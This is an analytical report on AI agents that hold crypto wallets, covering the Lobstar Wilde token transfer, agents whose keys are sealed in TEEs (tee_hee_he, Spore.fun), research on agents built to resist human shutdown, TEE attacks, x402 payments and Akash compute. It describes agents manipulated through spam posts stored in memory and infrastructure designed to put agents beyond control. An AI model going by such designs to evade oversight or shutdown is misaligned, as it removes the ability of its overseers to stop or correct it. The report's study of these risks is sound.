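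Two days later an X user asked the agent for 4 SOL to pay for his uncle's tetanus treatment, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. The agent sent him its entire stock of LOBSTAR, about 52.4 million tokens, or 5% of the supply, worth $441,788 on paper.

Accounts of the cause differ. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, attributes the transfer to a misreading of the request. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) cites observers who suspected a decimal error. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) reports that the agent's session had crashed, which erased its record of the tokens it already held but left the wallet files intact. After the restart,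 the agent treated its whole balance as tokens it had just bought and sent them all.

The crash explanation is the most convincing because it accounts for the size of the payment. A misplaced decimal point would have multiplied the intended gift by ten or a hundred, and the result would have equaled the agent's full balance only by coincidence.

The blockchain recorded the agent's holdings correctly throughout, but the balance alone would not have prevented the mistake, because the program also needed a record of which tokens it had owned before the crash. A simpler protection is a spending limit in the wallet. With a limit of $500 a payment, the agent would have lost at most $500 on that transfer, however wrong its figure for its balance was. But someone has to set the limit and approve exceptions, and that person would have some of a manager's power. Truth Terminal could not have made this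 mistake, because Ayrey had to make its payments.

The recipient sold part of the gift for about $40,000. He kept some tokens, so that sum isn't the value of the full holding, but it illustrates how little cash a holding with a high quoted value may bring. The quoted value also changed. COIN360 reports that LOBSTAR later rose 190%, from $0.0038 to $0.011, as the blunder attracted attention. At those prices the 52.4 million tokens were worth about $200,000 and $576,000. This may be why the agent's post about the accident, which ForkLog quotes, put the gift at "a quarter million dollars".

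The rise in LOBSTAR's price added roughly $7 million to the paper value of the other 95% of the tokens. The accident was good publicity for LOBSTAR's holders, whereas an ordinary company that accidentally gave away most of its assets would expect its share price to fall.

### The account on X

These tokens depend on attention, so an agent's social media account can matter as much as its wallet. Chaffer and colleagues studied agents on X because they considered it the main public place to watch agents join discussions. They chose lively, coherent conversations, so their examples don't show how much of the agents' output anyone read.

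Such an agent depends on X, which operates off-chain. X can't move the agent's tokens, but it can suspend the agent's account and so cut off most of the attention that gives the tokens their price. The agent could open an account elsewhere, but it would have to rebuild its audience and convince people that the new account was genuine, which traders who had seen many imitation tokens would have reason to doubt.

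The operator's accounts are another weakness. Pirate Wires reports that a man in Australia hacked Ayrey, cheated token buyers and lost the money in online casinos. A thief who controls those accounts doesn't need the private key to the agent's wallet, because people will buy a token they believe the agent or its creator has endorsed.

X suspended ElizaOS's account in 2025, and Eliza Labs, the company behind the project, sued X. An agent with no company or custodian would have had nobody to sue on its behalf.

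## AI agents whose keys are sealed in hardware

The people behind Truth Terminal and AIXBT could access the agents' private keys. As long as a person can copy an agent's key, outsiders must trust that person's claim that the agent makes its own payments. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor, can remove the need for a human key holder. The agent's program runs inside the TEE and creates and keeps its private key there. In late 2024, developers tried this with tee_hee_he, a chatbot on X, and with the agents of Spore.fun, which launched tokens to pay for their own servers.

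### What the chip's signature proves

On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read the memory of every program. A TEE blocks this access, as Allen and colleagues explain, but an outsider can't see whether a distant program is running in one at all. The processor therefore also signs a statement, called a remote attestation, which works as follows:

1. The developers publish their source code. Anyone can build the program from it and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
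2. The processor computes the hash of the program it has actually loaded.
3. The program creates a private key and gives the processor the matching public address.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the hash, the address and the version of its own firmware. The signature traces back to a key that belongs to the chip maker.
5. An outsider checks the signature, compares the two hashes and reads the source code to see what the program can do with its private key.

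If the hashes match and the code has no way to export the key, nobody outside the TEE should have the key. The attestation does not show that the program is safe. A program that sent all its money to its author could still get a valid attestation, and an outsider would find out only by reading the code.

The attestation also doesn't verify the information that reaches the program. If AIXBT had run in a TEE, the hardware would have kept its key secret, but the agent would still have followed the thief's instructions and signed the payment.

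### tee_hee_he's first week

Staff of the AI company Nous Research and the blockchain groups Flashbots and Teleport launched the AI agent tee_hee_he on 29 October 2024. They wanted to rule out a hidden human author, which Truth Terminal's followers could not do. Nous Research's *Setting your pet rock free* describes how they gave up access.

The X account was harder to secure than the wallet. The program could create an Ethereum key inside the TEE, but people had opened the X account and knew its password. The developers gave the program the login for an email account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no way to recover a lost password. Using a browser inside the TEE, the program checked that the email account had no recovery options and changed its password. It then changed the password on X, linked the X account to that email address, removed any phone number and connected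 apps, and ended all other sessions.

The processor signed an attestation containing the account's name only after this, so a valid attestation meant that the developers no longer had the password. From then on, the program posted every 30 minutes.

The developers also included a way for people to recover the account or pass it to another AI. Seven days after launch, the program would print the account's credentials to a log that its administrator could read. An attestation from the first day would still have a valid signature on the eighth, so someone who checked only the signature would not learn that people could log in again. They could find the deadline by reading the code.

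During that week the developers could still switch off the one machine that ran the program. Nous Research describes a timed release for the account's credentials, but not for the wallet's key. If the machine held the only copy of that key, switching it off would also have made any ether in the wallet inaccessible.

The language model ran outside the TEE. The program sent its queries to OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to AI models, and the developers trusted it to run the chosen model faithfully. The attestation would have remained valid even if OpenRouter had substituted another model or edited the replies. Nvidia now sells graphics processors with a similar protected mode that can cover the language model too. According to Allen and colleagues, this mode slows a small language model by less than 7% and a large one hardly at all.

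X and Cock.li also kept control over the accounts. X could suspend the account or reset its password, and the TEE could not prevent either. Cock.li runs the mail server, so its administrators could presumably have opened the mailbox and requested a new password from X. The lack of a recovery option only stopped the developers from asking Cock.li for access in the usual way.

*Seers X AI agent*, a forum thread by the developers of another agent that used a TEE, reports that X took down the agent's account. The developers weren't sure which rule it had broken.

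A private key partly protects an agent from the platform it posts on. As Nous Research points out, the agent could sign each post with its key, and readers could ignore any post without a valid signature. X could still silence the agent but could not impersonate it.

The launch also attracted speculators. According to the timeline in Phala's *truth of AI Agent*, the agent had been live for 89 minutes when an outsider created a token called TEE. Nous Research said the experiment had no connection with any token.

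### Fourteen agents on Spore.fun

Unlike tee_hee_he, whose developers supplied its machine, Spore.fun's agents had to pay rent for theirs. Marvin Tong and colleagues at Phala, a network that rents out TEE servers, launched the project on 25 December 2024. Each agent created a token on Pump.fun, promoted it on X and paid Phala from its own treasury. When an agent's tokens reached the $500,000 needed to reproduce, its program created a wallet and a token for a child agent, then copied the parent's settings to the child with random changes.

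Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, studied the project from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, all but 946 of them replies, and traced the agents' tokens and wallets on the Solana blockchain. They also interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each. Phala supplied some of the data, so the study is not fully independent of the company that ran the experiment.

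The original agent and its descendants numbered 14. On 18 May 2025 only the original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet and tokens worth $1.1 million on paper.

| Generation | Agents | Average children per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

In the third generation, the agents averaged fewer than one child each, too few for the population to grow. The sample is too small to determine why. The tokens of the second-generation agents, Adam and Eve, attracted heavy speculation almost as soon as they appeared. Hu and Rong also mention a later slump in the market for such coins, which would have hurt even an agent whose program worked well.

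It is also unclear how many agents were shut down because they couldn't pay for computing. Hu and Rong list this as one cause of termination but don't count the cases. They also describe a rule that destroyed any agent whose tokens failed to reach $500,000 within a set period, such as 14 days. A developer in another study said the server stopped running any agent whose market value had fallen for two weeks. Under either rule, an agent with enough money for computing could still be shut down because traders had lost interest in its token.

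### What people still did for the agents

The study describes a good deal of human intervention in Spore.fun, although Phala advertises that the agents evolve "without human intervention". Much of it was a response to traders known as snipers, some of whom used bots. The wallets that paid for new tokens were public, so snipers could anticipate a launch and buy up the child agent's first tokens in the same block. This left little for other buyers and drained the money the child needed.

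The developers patched the agent to split the launch money among seven candidate tokens and keep the one that snipers had bought least. Ordinary buyers complained that this hurt them too. In the next version, the agent created candidates one at a time, dropped any with suspicious early purchases, and announced a token only when the buying looked genuine. Hu and Rong consider these patches crucial to the survival of later generations, which therefore survived more because programmers repaired the agents between generations than because of natural selection.

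People also influenced the children's traits in ways other than token holders' votes. When a developer suggested adding community proposals to the next generation's "DNA", the settings it would inherit, Adam rejected such features in a post, while Eve welcomed them. The two had identical code, so Hu and Rong attribute their different responses to the agents' different memories of conversations on X and to the randomness of language models, not to any intention.

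The agents' posts prompted the split, but it was a person, Tong, who then turned their disagreement into two sets of rules. Adam's descendants would launch without protection from snipers, and most would probably fail. Eve's descendants would accept proposals from people and limit how much each buyer could contribute. They would also set aside fixed parts of the treasury for running costs and give the parent a share of profits.

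People without a vote could still influence the agents, which stored every reply and mention they received. Trolls found they could make an agent repeat an insult by sending it the same phrase many times. In another case, spammers kept posting about "Betty's token" until an agent recorded the token in its memory as its own. The TEE protected that memory from the machine's operator, but anyone with an X account could add to it.

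X had more formal control. It limits each account to 2,400 posts a day and requires developers who use its programming interface to keep a verified phone number on file. In April 2025 it also banned "inauthentic" accounts, which gave it another reason to remove agents.

### Why developers want agents without key holders

*Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) is based on interviews with 13 people who had worked with such agents, most of them developers or founders of blockchain projects. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The paper also analyzes ten public recordings, eight of them from a 2025 conference on AI agents and Ethereum.

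The main motive for sealing the keys was distrust of people. One developer said buyers trusted an agent's token because the agent held the keys and no human could dump the tokens on the market. Sealing the keys does stop the developer from selling the agent's tokens directly, but the agent can still sell them if its code allows. The developer may also have kept tokens in a separate wallet, which the attestation doesn't cover.

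The participants disagreed about what counts as a decentralized agent. A manager at a finance company pointed out that the models and the logic connecting them usually don't run on a blockchain, and that the agents mostly interact with people on centralized platforms. A game developer said that most agents would stop working if they lost their data or access to outside services. Both descriptions fit tee_hee_he, which needed OpenRouter to generate its posts and X to publish them.

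Participants also worried about what would happen if a sealed agent misbehaved. Some wanted human "counselors" who could veto risky actions, or a multisig that could freeze an agent. An off-switch brings back the human control that the TEE was meant to remove, but without one, users must trust a language model that makes mistakes and that strangers can manipulate. Hu and colleagues treat this as the central dilemma of the technology. One developer said it is hard to prove that an agent has shut down for good and won't restart elsewhere.

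Hu and colleagues recruited participants by contacting known developers and asking them for referrals. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what builders hope for, but weaker evidence of what the public thinks or how well the agents work. The participants' criticisms are more credible because they came from people with a stake in the technology's success.

### Six layers and nobody to blame

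*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, February 2026) proposes that an agent's resistance to human control comes from the infrastructure it runs on, not from its intelligence. A program becomes harder to stop if its key sits in a TEE, independent owners supply its machines and a blockchain holds its money.

They divide that infrastructure into six layers and argue that responsibility is spread thinly across them. They call this diffused accountability, because everyone contributes to the agent's operation and each has a reason not to answer for the agent's actions.

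| Layer | Who runs it | Their reason not to answer for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cables and data centers | Telecommunications companies | They carry traffic whatever it contains |
| Internet protocols | Internet providers | They route data without reading it |
| Blockchain | Validators | They process valid transactions whatever the purpose |
| Market for computing power | Owners of machines | They can't see what a sealed program does |
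| TEE | Chip maker | It can't reach into the TEE from a distance |
| Agent | The agent itself | It is not a legal person |

The table helps explain why a victim might struggle to find someone to sue, but it overstates how hard it is to stop an agent. The owner of a machine can turn it off without knowing what a program on it is doing. Validators are also less neutral than Hu and Rong suggest, since some of Ethereum's excluded blacklisted addresses and Sui's froze a thief's funds.

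Hu and Rong acknowledge that an agent is vulnerable to failure at any layer. Suppose that an agent needs all six, and that each has an independent 5% chance of failing it in a given year. The chance that it gets through the year is

$$0.95^6 \approx 0.74.$$

Adding layers lowers that figure and having spare suppliers raises it, so an agent's resistance depends mostly on whether it can replace each supplier.

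The paper's examples are also weaker than its theory. It says that even the developers of Spore.fun's agents could not terminate them once they were running. But *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu and Rong's own 2025 study, says the developers had a kill switch that could stop any agent at will. The 2025 account is more credible because it is based on interviews with the developers, one of whom described installing such a switch. Freysa, an experiment in which people tried to persuade a model to release a prize fund, fits the theory better but is much narrower. According to Hu and Rong, nobody could override the model's decisions, but it decided only whether to pay out the prize.

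The court cases over DAOs suggest that judges would look past the layers to the people who ran or promoted the business. A developer in *Trustless Autonomy* expected the same. His team had not launched the token tied to its agent, but he thought that keeping the agent running made the team legally responsible for whatever the agent did. A plaintiff would have a harder case if the developers had truly given up control, as with the Tornado Cash pools.

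### The chip maker and the host

An outsider who accepts an attestation is trusting the company whose key signed it. Allen and colleagues note that nothing in the design would prevent a chip maker, working with a spy agency, from issuing valid attestations for a fake TEE. This would not necessarily let them read the memory of an agent that was already running. But if an agent relied on a false attestation and moved its keys to a new machine, it would be giving them the keys.

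The host is a more immediate danger because it has physical control of the machine. In 2025 researchers published several attacks that let someone with physical access to a server extract secrets from a TEE. The earlier ones worked only on an older type of memory. According to SecurityWeek, an attack called TEE.fail, disclosed that October, also worked on the latest protections from Intel and AMD and undermined the attestations of Nvidia's graphics processors. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that criminals had used it.

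Both manufacturers replied that their products were not designed to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) said the new research did not change its position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no fix. According to Allen and colleagues, manufacturers had given up some physical protection in their server chips so that a TEE could cover far more memory at little cost. That choice is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers, but it suits an agent less well because the agent needs protection from the host.

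*TEE Anchor* (2026) says that a full repair would require new hardware, and that guarded data centers are harder to attack because strangers can't get at the machines. But an agent that moves to one depends on the company that guards it. If it rents from many small owners instead, no single company can shut it down, but each owner can open their machine's case. An owner who earns a modest rent might be tempted by a wallet like the original Spore.fun agent's, which held $114,072.

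Guards don't help against every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to use software alone to extract a root secret from one generation of AMD server chips.

Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, tried to reduce the reliance on chip makers by building an agent whose neural network is computed from its private key. A blockchain stores a fingerprint of the network and, before accepting each step, checks a mathematical proof that the agent is still using that network. No chip maker has to vouch for the result. The agent ran for 2.36 days on a Solana test network.

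The method is far from replacing a TEE for a language model. Suzuki's network has 416 weights, the numbers that determine a network's behavior, while language models have billions. Nobody can train the weights, because the key determines them. Suzuki acknowledges that the operator can still halt or seize the agent.

### Who approves the next version

Repairing an agent's software changes the program's hash, so the new version can use the old wallet only if something releases the key to it. In *Trustless Autonomy*, a Spore.fun developer described a key management system that would do this, in which a single key holder, a multisig or a DAO's voting rules could govern updates.

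Whoever approves updates can take the money without ever seeing the private key, by approving a version that sends the whole balance to their own address. The attestation for that version would be valid. Outsiders who compared the hashes would see that the program had changed, but probably too late unless the system imposed a delay.

The developers could avoid this by allowing no updates, as Tornado Cash's developers did with their pools. But if researchers later found a flaw in the agent's processor, the agent could move to a safer one only if its original code included a way to do so.

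## What AI agents buy with their wallets

An agent whose private key nobody can copy still needs sellers who accept cryptocurrency, and most websites that sell data or computing are set up for customers with an account and a bank card. In May 2025 Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, introduced a payment protocol called x402, which lets a program pay for a single request without opening an account. By September 2026 programs had used it for more than 138 million payments on one blockchain, though AI agents seem to have spent only a small part of the money.

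### One purchase through x402

The web's technical standards have included the status code 402, "Payment Required", since 1997. According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), the code stayed in reserve because nobody had a practical way to charge tiny sums for web pages. An x402 purchase has five steps:

1. The agent requests something from a server, such as a page of market data.
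2. The server returns code 402 with a price, an address to pay and the tokens the seller accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorization to transfer that amount, usually in a stablecoin, and the agent repeats its request with the authorization attached.
4. A go-between called a facilitator checks the authorization, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
5. The server delivers the data.

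The agent signs for a fixed amount, so the facilitator can't charge it more, but the facilitator can refuse to submit the payment. The facilitator pays the network's fee, so the agent can buy things while holding only stablecoins.

Facilitators could be another off-chain chokepoint. *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), by the data company Bitquery, counts about two months of payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built. Twenty wallets submitted nine out of ten payments. One other wallet had funded all twenty in identical instalments, so they probably belong to a single operator, which Bitquery could not identify. Almost 75,000 seller addresses relied on this operator. It covered network fees of about a fifth of the typical payment, and x402 itself gives a facilitator no fee in return. If the operator stopped covering the network fees, those sellers would need another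 facilitator.

### 138 million payments

Chainalysis published its count on 14 October 2026 in *North America: Inside the Growth of Agentic Commerce*. The running total on Base rose from about 1,500 payments in mid-2025 (Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*) to roughly 138.5 million by the end of September 2026 (Ishtiaque, 2026, *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*).

The figure counts payments, not users or dollars, as the Turkish news report *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı* points out. More than 87% of the payments were between a hundredth of a cent and 10 cents. FintecDaily puts x402 payments on all blockchains at over 165 million, worth more than $50 million, which is an average of about 30 cents. The average is well above the typical payment because a minority of larger payments carry most of the money. If 87% of the payments on every chain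 were for at most 10 cents, together they came to no more than

$$0.87 \times 165 \text{ million} \times 0.10 \approx 14.4 \text{ million dollars}.$$

The other 13% would then account for at least $35 million.

The largest category was inference (answers from AI models), followed by data and search services. Buyers also paid for financial analysis and software code checks. wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* reports that wallets in the United States made 88.1% of the payments for AI models and wallets in China 0.1%, while Chinese wallets dominated payments for code and security checks. These shares cover only payments that Chainalysis could link to a country.

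The median time between a new wallet's first deposit and its first payment also fell, from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Of the wallets first funded in the third quarter of 2025, 70.6% received more money within 30 days, compared with 89.3% of those first funded in the second quarter of 2026. Grigera Naón takes this as a sign that developers are paying for continuing work instead of one-off experiments. But Chainalysis included only wallets that made payments on at least two different days, so the calculation left out most one-off experiments.

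Grigera Naón describes the usual arrangement as an allowance. A developer puts stablecoins in the wallet, and the agent spends them without needing approval for each purchase. An agent that depends on this allowance eventually has to stop buying if the developer loses interest and stops refilling the wallet.

### How many of the buyers are agents

Chainalysis focused on x402 because Coinbase designed it for agents, but buyers don't have to be agents. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) points out that a scheduled script, a load test or a person paying themselves leaves the same record on the blockchain as an agent. Some data companies don't distinguish between them. Dune, for example, classes x402 payments, with "high" confidence, as commerce between businesses. It identifies the payments partly by the addresses of known facilitators, which show how a payment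 reached the blockchain but not why it was made.

Hodge took the payments that known facilitators had handled on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025, then removed addresses that paid themselves, large flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. A permissive test set the upper limit on the agents' share by counting any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. A strict test set the lower limit. It also required the payer to maintain this pattern for months, and either to appear in a public registry of agents or to buy from more than one seller.

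| What the figure includes | Value |
|---|---|
| Everything known facilitators handled | $52.7 million |
| What was left after the first step | $25.6 million |
| Payers that passed the permissive test | About $1.9 million |
| Payers that passed the strict test | About $154,000 |

The strict figure is roughly $10,000 a month. By either test, most of the money that passed through x402 did not come from agents.

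Hodge concedes that the tests may miss some agents, since an agent that always buys the same service at the same price looks like a script. Varying prices are also weak evidence of an agent. Bitquery found a wallet on Base that made 13.2 million payments to a single address in 52 days, or about three a second, at around 0.7 cents each. It paid 183,820 different prices, but its owner may have been running a metered service, testing a system or inflating the numbers. If Chainalysis included these payments, one wallet made nearly a tenth of the 138 million it counted.

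On Polygon, a few hundred addresses sent 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen others. According to Bitquery, these payments and those involving the busy wallet on Base made up 83% of the payments it attributed to agents. The rest came to about 2.2 million payments a month.

Bitquery's headline figure of $2.6 billion for August 2026 is much larger because it covers every payment made with the same kind of signature. About 88% of that money went through a single Arbitrum contract that moves USDC between blockchains and has nothing to do with agents.

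An ownerless firm would also need customers, and selling to other programs has so far earned most sellers very little. In August, 54,383 addresses on Base received a payment, and the median address took in $2.50. A firm with a server bill of $10 a day would need about 120 times the median to pay it. One business may use many addresses, so the median may understate what some sellers earned. Fewer than 6% of the addresses that sold something in July sold anything in August, but roughly three-quarters of the 1,300 or so that received at least ten payments in July were still selling in August.

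### Spending limits and account holders

Coinbase also offers wallets that let people's AI agents pay for things. When it announced Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026, it said agents were "stuck waiting for human approval at every financial decision point", according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Users can limit how much an agent spends per session and per transaction.

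An agent needs both a limit on each payment and a cap on each session. With only a $1 payment limit, a program that paid as often as the busy wallet on Base could spend $10,800 in an hour. A $50 session cap would stop it in under 20 seconds, provided the program could not start a new session by itself.

Coinbase for Agents followed on 11 June and works through assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT. The user connects an existing Coinbase account and sets spending limits (Riley, 2026, *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*). The agent can then trade cryptocurrency and derivatives and make purchases through x402. The user can ask for a single recommendation, have the agent make one trade a day for a week, or let it run a whole strategy.

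The user also decides whether the agent draws on the main balance or works from a separate portfolio, without seeing the user's other holdings. Coinbase said it would soon add more precise rules on trade size, total spending and what the agent may interact with.

The agent spends money from the customer's Coinbase account, and the customer can revoke its permission to do so. Coinbase can also stop the spending by restricting the account.

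*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) treats such arrangements as delegation, in which software acts but a person or institution remains legally responsible. Gong argues that the economic value comes from expanding what people can safely delegate, not from maximizing agents' freedom, and calls this "bounded autonomy". Coinbase's limits fit this description, but an ownerless firm has nobody to set limits or answer for the agent.

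Limits set in advance matter especially with x402 because nobody reviews a payment after the agent signs it and before the facilitator submits it. Hodge notes that controls designed for human spending also work badly here, since the payments are too small to trigger most limits on value and there are too many of them for most limits on the number of payments. Registries let people declare that they own an agent's address, but few do, so someone harmed by an agent may not be able to find out who owns it.

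### Whether a wallet makes an agent autonomous

Allen and colleagues argued that a wallet gives an agent automation but not autonomy, and how people use x402 mostly supports this. Developers typically supply the money, and wallet products like Coinbase's let users set spending limits. A wallet can still make an agent more capable, since the agent can pay to use a stronger AI model for help with a hard task. But a prepaid account with the model's provider would have the same effect, so the benefit comes from having money, not from the blockchain.

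If an AI agent refilled its wallet from its own sales, it would be harder to say whether it was independent. Someone might still control its private key or server, but an agent could hardly be independent without a wallet.

Allen and colleagues also say blockchains are harder to censor, at least in principle. This matters less than it seems for x402 payments. Hodge found that 99.6% of the money moved in USDC, which Circle can freeze whatever the blockchain's validators do. TFTC, a Bitcoin publication, expects the claim that anyone can use these payments to face its real test when Circle first freezes an agent's USDC in a high-profile case, or when Coinbase first restricts an agent's access to Base.

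An agent can still start using a blockchain without anyone's approval, since a new address works until somebody acts against it. Keeping a small balance also limits how much money a freeze can lock up. But if all its money comes from one customer's Coinbase account, restricting that account cuts off the agent's funding, however many addresses the agent uses.

### Cards, prepaid balances and known customers

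Other companies have designed payment systems for agents around a known customer. Google's AP2 is a way to verify that a user authorized an agent's purchases. ACP, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets a user buy from a shop without leaving a conversation with an AI assistant. Neither competes with x402 for every kind of payment. According to BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?*, Circle told Chainalysis that card networks handle purchases that consumers ask an agent to make, while stablecoins handle payments between machines. Circle has an interest in this division because it issues the stablecoin USDC, but the fees on very small payments give its claim some support.

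Nobody would charge a card 0.6 cents at a time, since the fee would be far larger than the price. But a customer can pay a supplier once in advance and use up the balance. Suppose that a card payment costs 30 cents plus 2.9%, and that a blockchain transfer costs 0.12 cents, a fifth of the typical payment on Base. For $n$ requests to one supplier at 0.6 cents each, the blockchain is cheaper if

$$0.0012\,n < 0.30 + 0.029 \times 0.006\,n, \quad\text{or}\quad n < 292.$$

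An agent that sends 1,000 requests to one supplier would pay about 47 cents in fees by card or $1.20 by blockchain. If it sent ten requests to each of 100 suppliers, the blockchain fees would still be $1.20, but the card fees would be about $30. The blockchain therefore suits an agent that buys a little from many sellers. The calculation leaves out the cost of obtaining stablecoins and assumes suppliers accept prepayment. Allen and colleagues say the crypto industry has mostly shown that agent payments are feasible, and still needs to measure their benefits over centralized alternatives.

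The technical division may not last either. Stripe and the Tempo blockchain have their own protocol, MPP, for payments between machines. TFTC writes that if MPP or a similar system won most of the market without settling payments on a blockchain, the claim that ordinary money can't handle these payments would be much weaker. Coinbase designed x402 to support other means of payment too, and Visa and Mastercard belong to the foundation that now oversees it.

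When an agent acts for a known customer, a bank or card company could check the same person and approve the same budget. The blockchain mainly helps the seller, who can serve a stranger for a fraction of a cent without opening an account. The buyer loses some protection, because an agent that pays for data and receives nothing can't dispute the charge as a cardholder can. A separate Coinbase checkout system on Base holds payments in escrow and allows refunds. According to Bitquery, it completed 168,413 payments in August and refunded 70. An agent can write off the loss on a 0.6-cent request and avoid that seller in future, but a $50 purchase would be worth disputing.

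## Markets that sell computing power for tokens

An AI agent needs a server to run its program and a language model to produce its text. On a decentralized compute market, independent owners sell the use of their machines for tokens. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that agents bid for computing power from their own wallets and pay with money they have earned, so that they never need a person's funds. Much of the buying process already works on Akash, a marketplace for rented machines, but the few agents with published accounts have done badly at earning money.

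### How Akash rents out machines

On Akash the buyer names a price and machine owners compete for the job, which makes it a reverse auction. Blockworks' *Akash Network Token Transparency Filing* sets out the steps:

1. Owners register their machines on Akash's blockchain.
2. The buyer packages a program with everything it needs to run, and writes a file describing the job.
3. Owners submit bids.
4. The buyer picks one, and the blockchain records a lease.
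5. The owner's software runs the job in a compartment separate from other customers' jobs.

The owners include data centers and, increasingly, people at home. Most AI models run on graphics processors, or GPUs. In February 2026, Akash opened a trial for owners of the RTX 4090 and 5090, two high-end gaming GPUs (Akash, 2026).

Since 23 March 2026, Akash customers have paid through a dollar credit called ACT. According to Javed (2026), writing on Akash's behalf in *Q1 2026 Report*, the customer's payment is used to buy AKT, the network's own token, on the open market, and that AKT is destroyed to create ACT. The machine owner receives the ACT and can exchange it for newly created AKT at the current price.

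Javed calls every job on the network "a deflationary event" for AKT, but a job shrinks the supply only if the price of AKT rises before the owner converts the payment back, or if the owner holds on to the ACT. Suppose a customer spends $100 when AKT costs $0.50, which destroys 200 AKT. If the owner converts the $100 back at the same price, the system creates 200 AKT and the supply returns to where it started. If the price has fallen to $0.40, the system creates 250 AKT, and the supply grows by 50.

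### Checking that the work was done

An Akash lease records who agreed to run a job, but not whether the machine ran it properly, so the buyer has to check. At a hackathon that Akash co-hosted in February 2026, one team built a program called AkashGuard to do this. According to Javed, it checks each running service every 30 seconds and uses a language model to diagnose any failure. If the model's confidence is above 70%, AkashGuard closes the job, opens a new one, accepts a machine owner's bid and waits until the replacement works. Maxwell's 2011 storage program would have needed much the same routine to rent its next server.

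AkashGuard can replace a server that has stopped, if AkashGuard itself runs elsewhere. It would not detect a server's owner copying the agent's private key. Sealed hardware could make copying harder, but according to Simplify's *Akash Network*, Akash was still developing the attestation tools a buyer would need to verify that the hardware was sealed.

Akash plans stricter checks for a market in which companies will buy GPU time months ahead. It intends to verify the hardware first and have validators check every lease hourly. If an owner stops providing GPU time, the system will look for a replacement. The pilot, planned for early 2027, will be open only to certified participants, which presumably rules out an anonymous program.

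On Bittensor, by contrast, operators compete to produce an output, validators score it, and the network pays the operators in newly issued tokens. On Chutes, an inference service on Bittensor, the output is answers from AI models. The scores matter more to an operator than any one customer's opinion, so an operator who can recognize a validator's test might use a good model for tests and a cheap one for customers.

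Cheating becomes much riskier if the tests look like ordinary requests. An operator who cheats on a tenth of all requests gets through $k$ random tests undetected with probability

$$0.9^k,$$

which is about 0.5% after 50 tests. The calculation assumes that a validator can always spot a bad answer. That is realistic for arithmetic, but much less so for an essay.

### How much computing people buy

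Javed reports that cumulative spending on Akash passed $5 million in the first quarter of 2026. That total covers the network's whole history and can only rise, so it is a poor measure of current demand. Quarterly figures from the research firm Messari, reported by Stocktwits, show that new leases rose 27.1% to 43,540 while lease revenue fell 45% to $253,250. That is less than $6 per new lease and about $1 million a year at that pace.

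The network is also small. Crypto AI Tracker puts its capacity in late 2025 at 587 GPUs. IndieBuidl's *Akash Network AKT* (2026), a post on a personal blog, counted 249 GPUs across 61 providers on 23 June 2026, with 119 in use. Those 249 would fill about 31 of the eight-GPU machines that Akash wants to trade in its advance market. Akash claimed more than 1,000 GPUs "deployed" in its review of 2025, which may include machines that had since left. A few hundred GPUs could still serve many small agents.

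Akash also sells model output directly, through a service called AkashML. According to Javed, AkashML handles 1.7 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter, the company that tee_hee_he used to reach its language model. These tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, not the tradable kind.

Customers don't cover the whole cost of the network, because AKT holders also pay through the creation of new tokens, which dilutes their stakes. The only estimate of how much comes from Own Your Mind, an anonymous ratings site. It puts new issuance at 8% of the supply a year, or about 7.1% after subtracting the AKT that customers' payments destroy, a net 5,500 a day. If 5,500 AKT a day offsets 0.9 percentage points, the full 8% is roughly

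$$5{,}500 \times \frac{8}{0.9} \approx 49{,}000 \text{ AKT a day}.$$

At $0.50 each, the price near the end of March, the new tokens would be worth about $24,000 a day, compared with daily lease revenue of about $2,800. This estimate relies on an anonymous source and may be wrong. Half of the new tokens also go into a community fund, so they are not all a discount for customers.

A market that pays its operators in newly issued tokens can charge customers less than the work costs. Suppose a job costs an operator $100 to run, the customer pays $40, and the operator also receives tokens worth $70. The operator makes $10. If the token's price halves, the operator loses $25 on the same job and has to raise the customer's price to $65 to break even. An agent that had budgeted $40 per job would then pay more than half again as much for the same work.

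### Whether the machines are cheaper

Akash says its customers save 70% to 85% on AI inference compared with SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service. But Akash chose the comparison, and SageMaker bundles software tools with the machines, so part of the difference may be the price of the tools.

Messari's figures allow a rough check on what customers actually paid. According to TokenPost, they used an average of 84 GPUs in the first quarter. Dividing the lease revenue by the hours in 90 days gives

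$$\frac{253{,}250}{84 \times 90 \times 24} \approx 1.40 \text{ dollars per GPU hour}.$$

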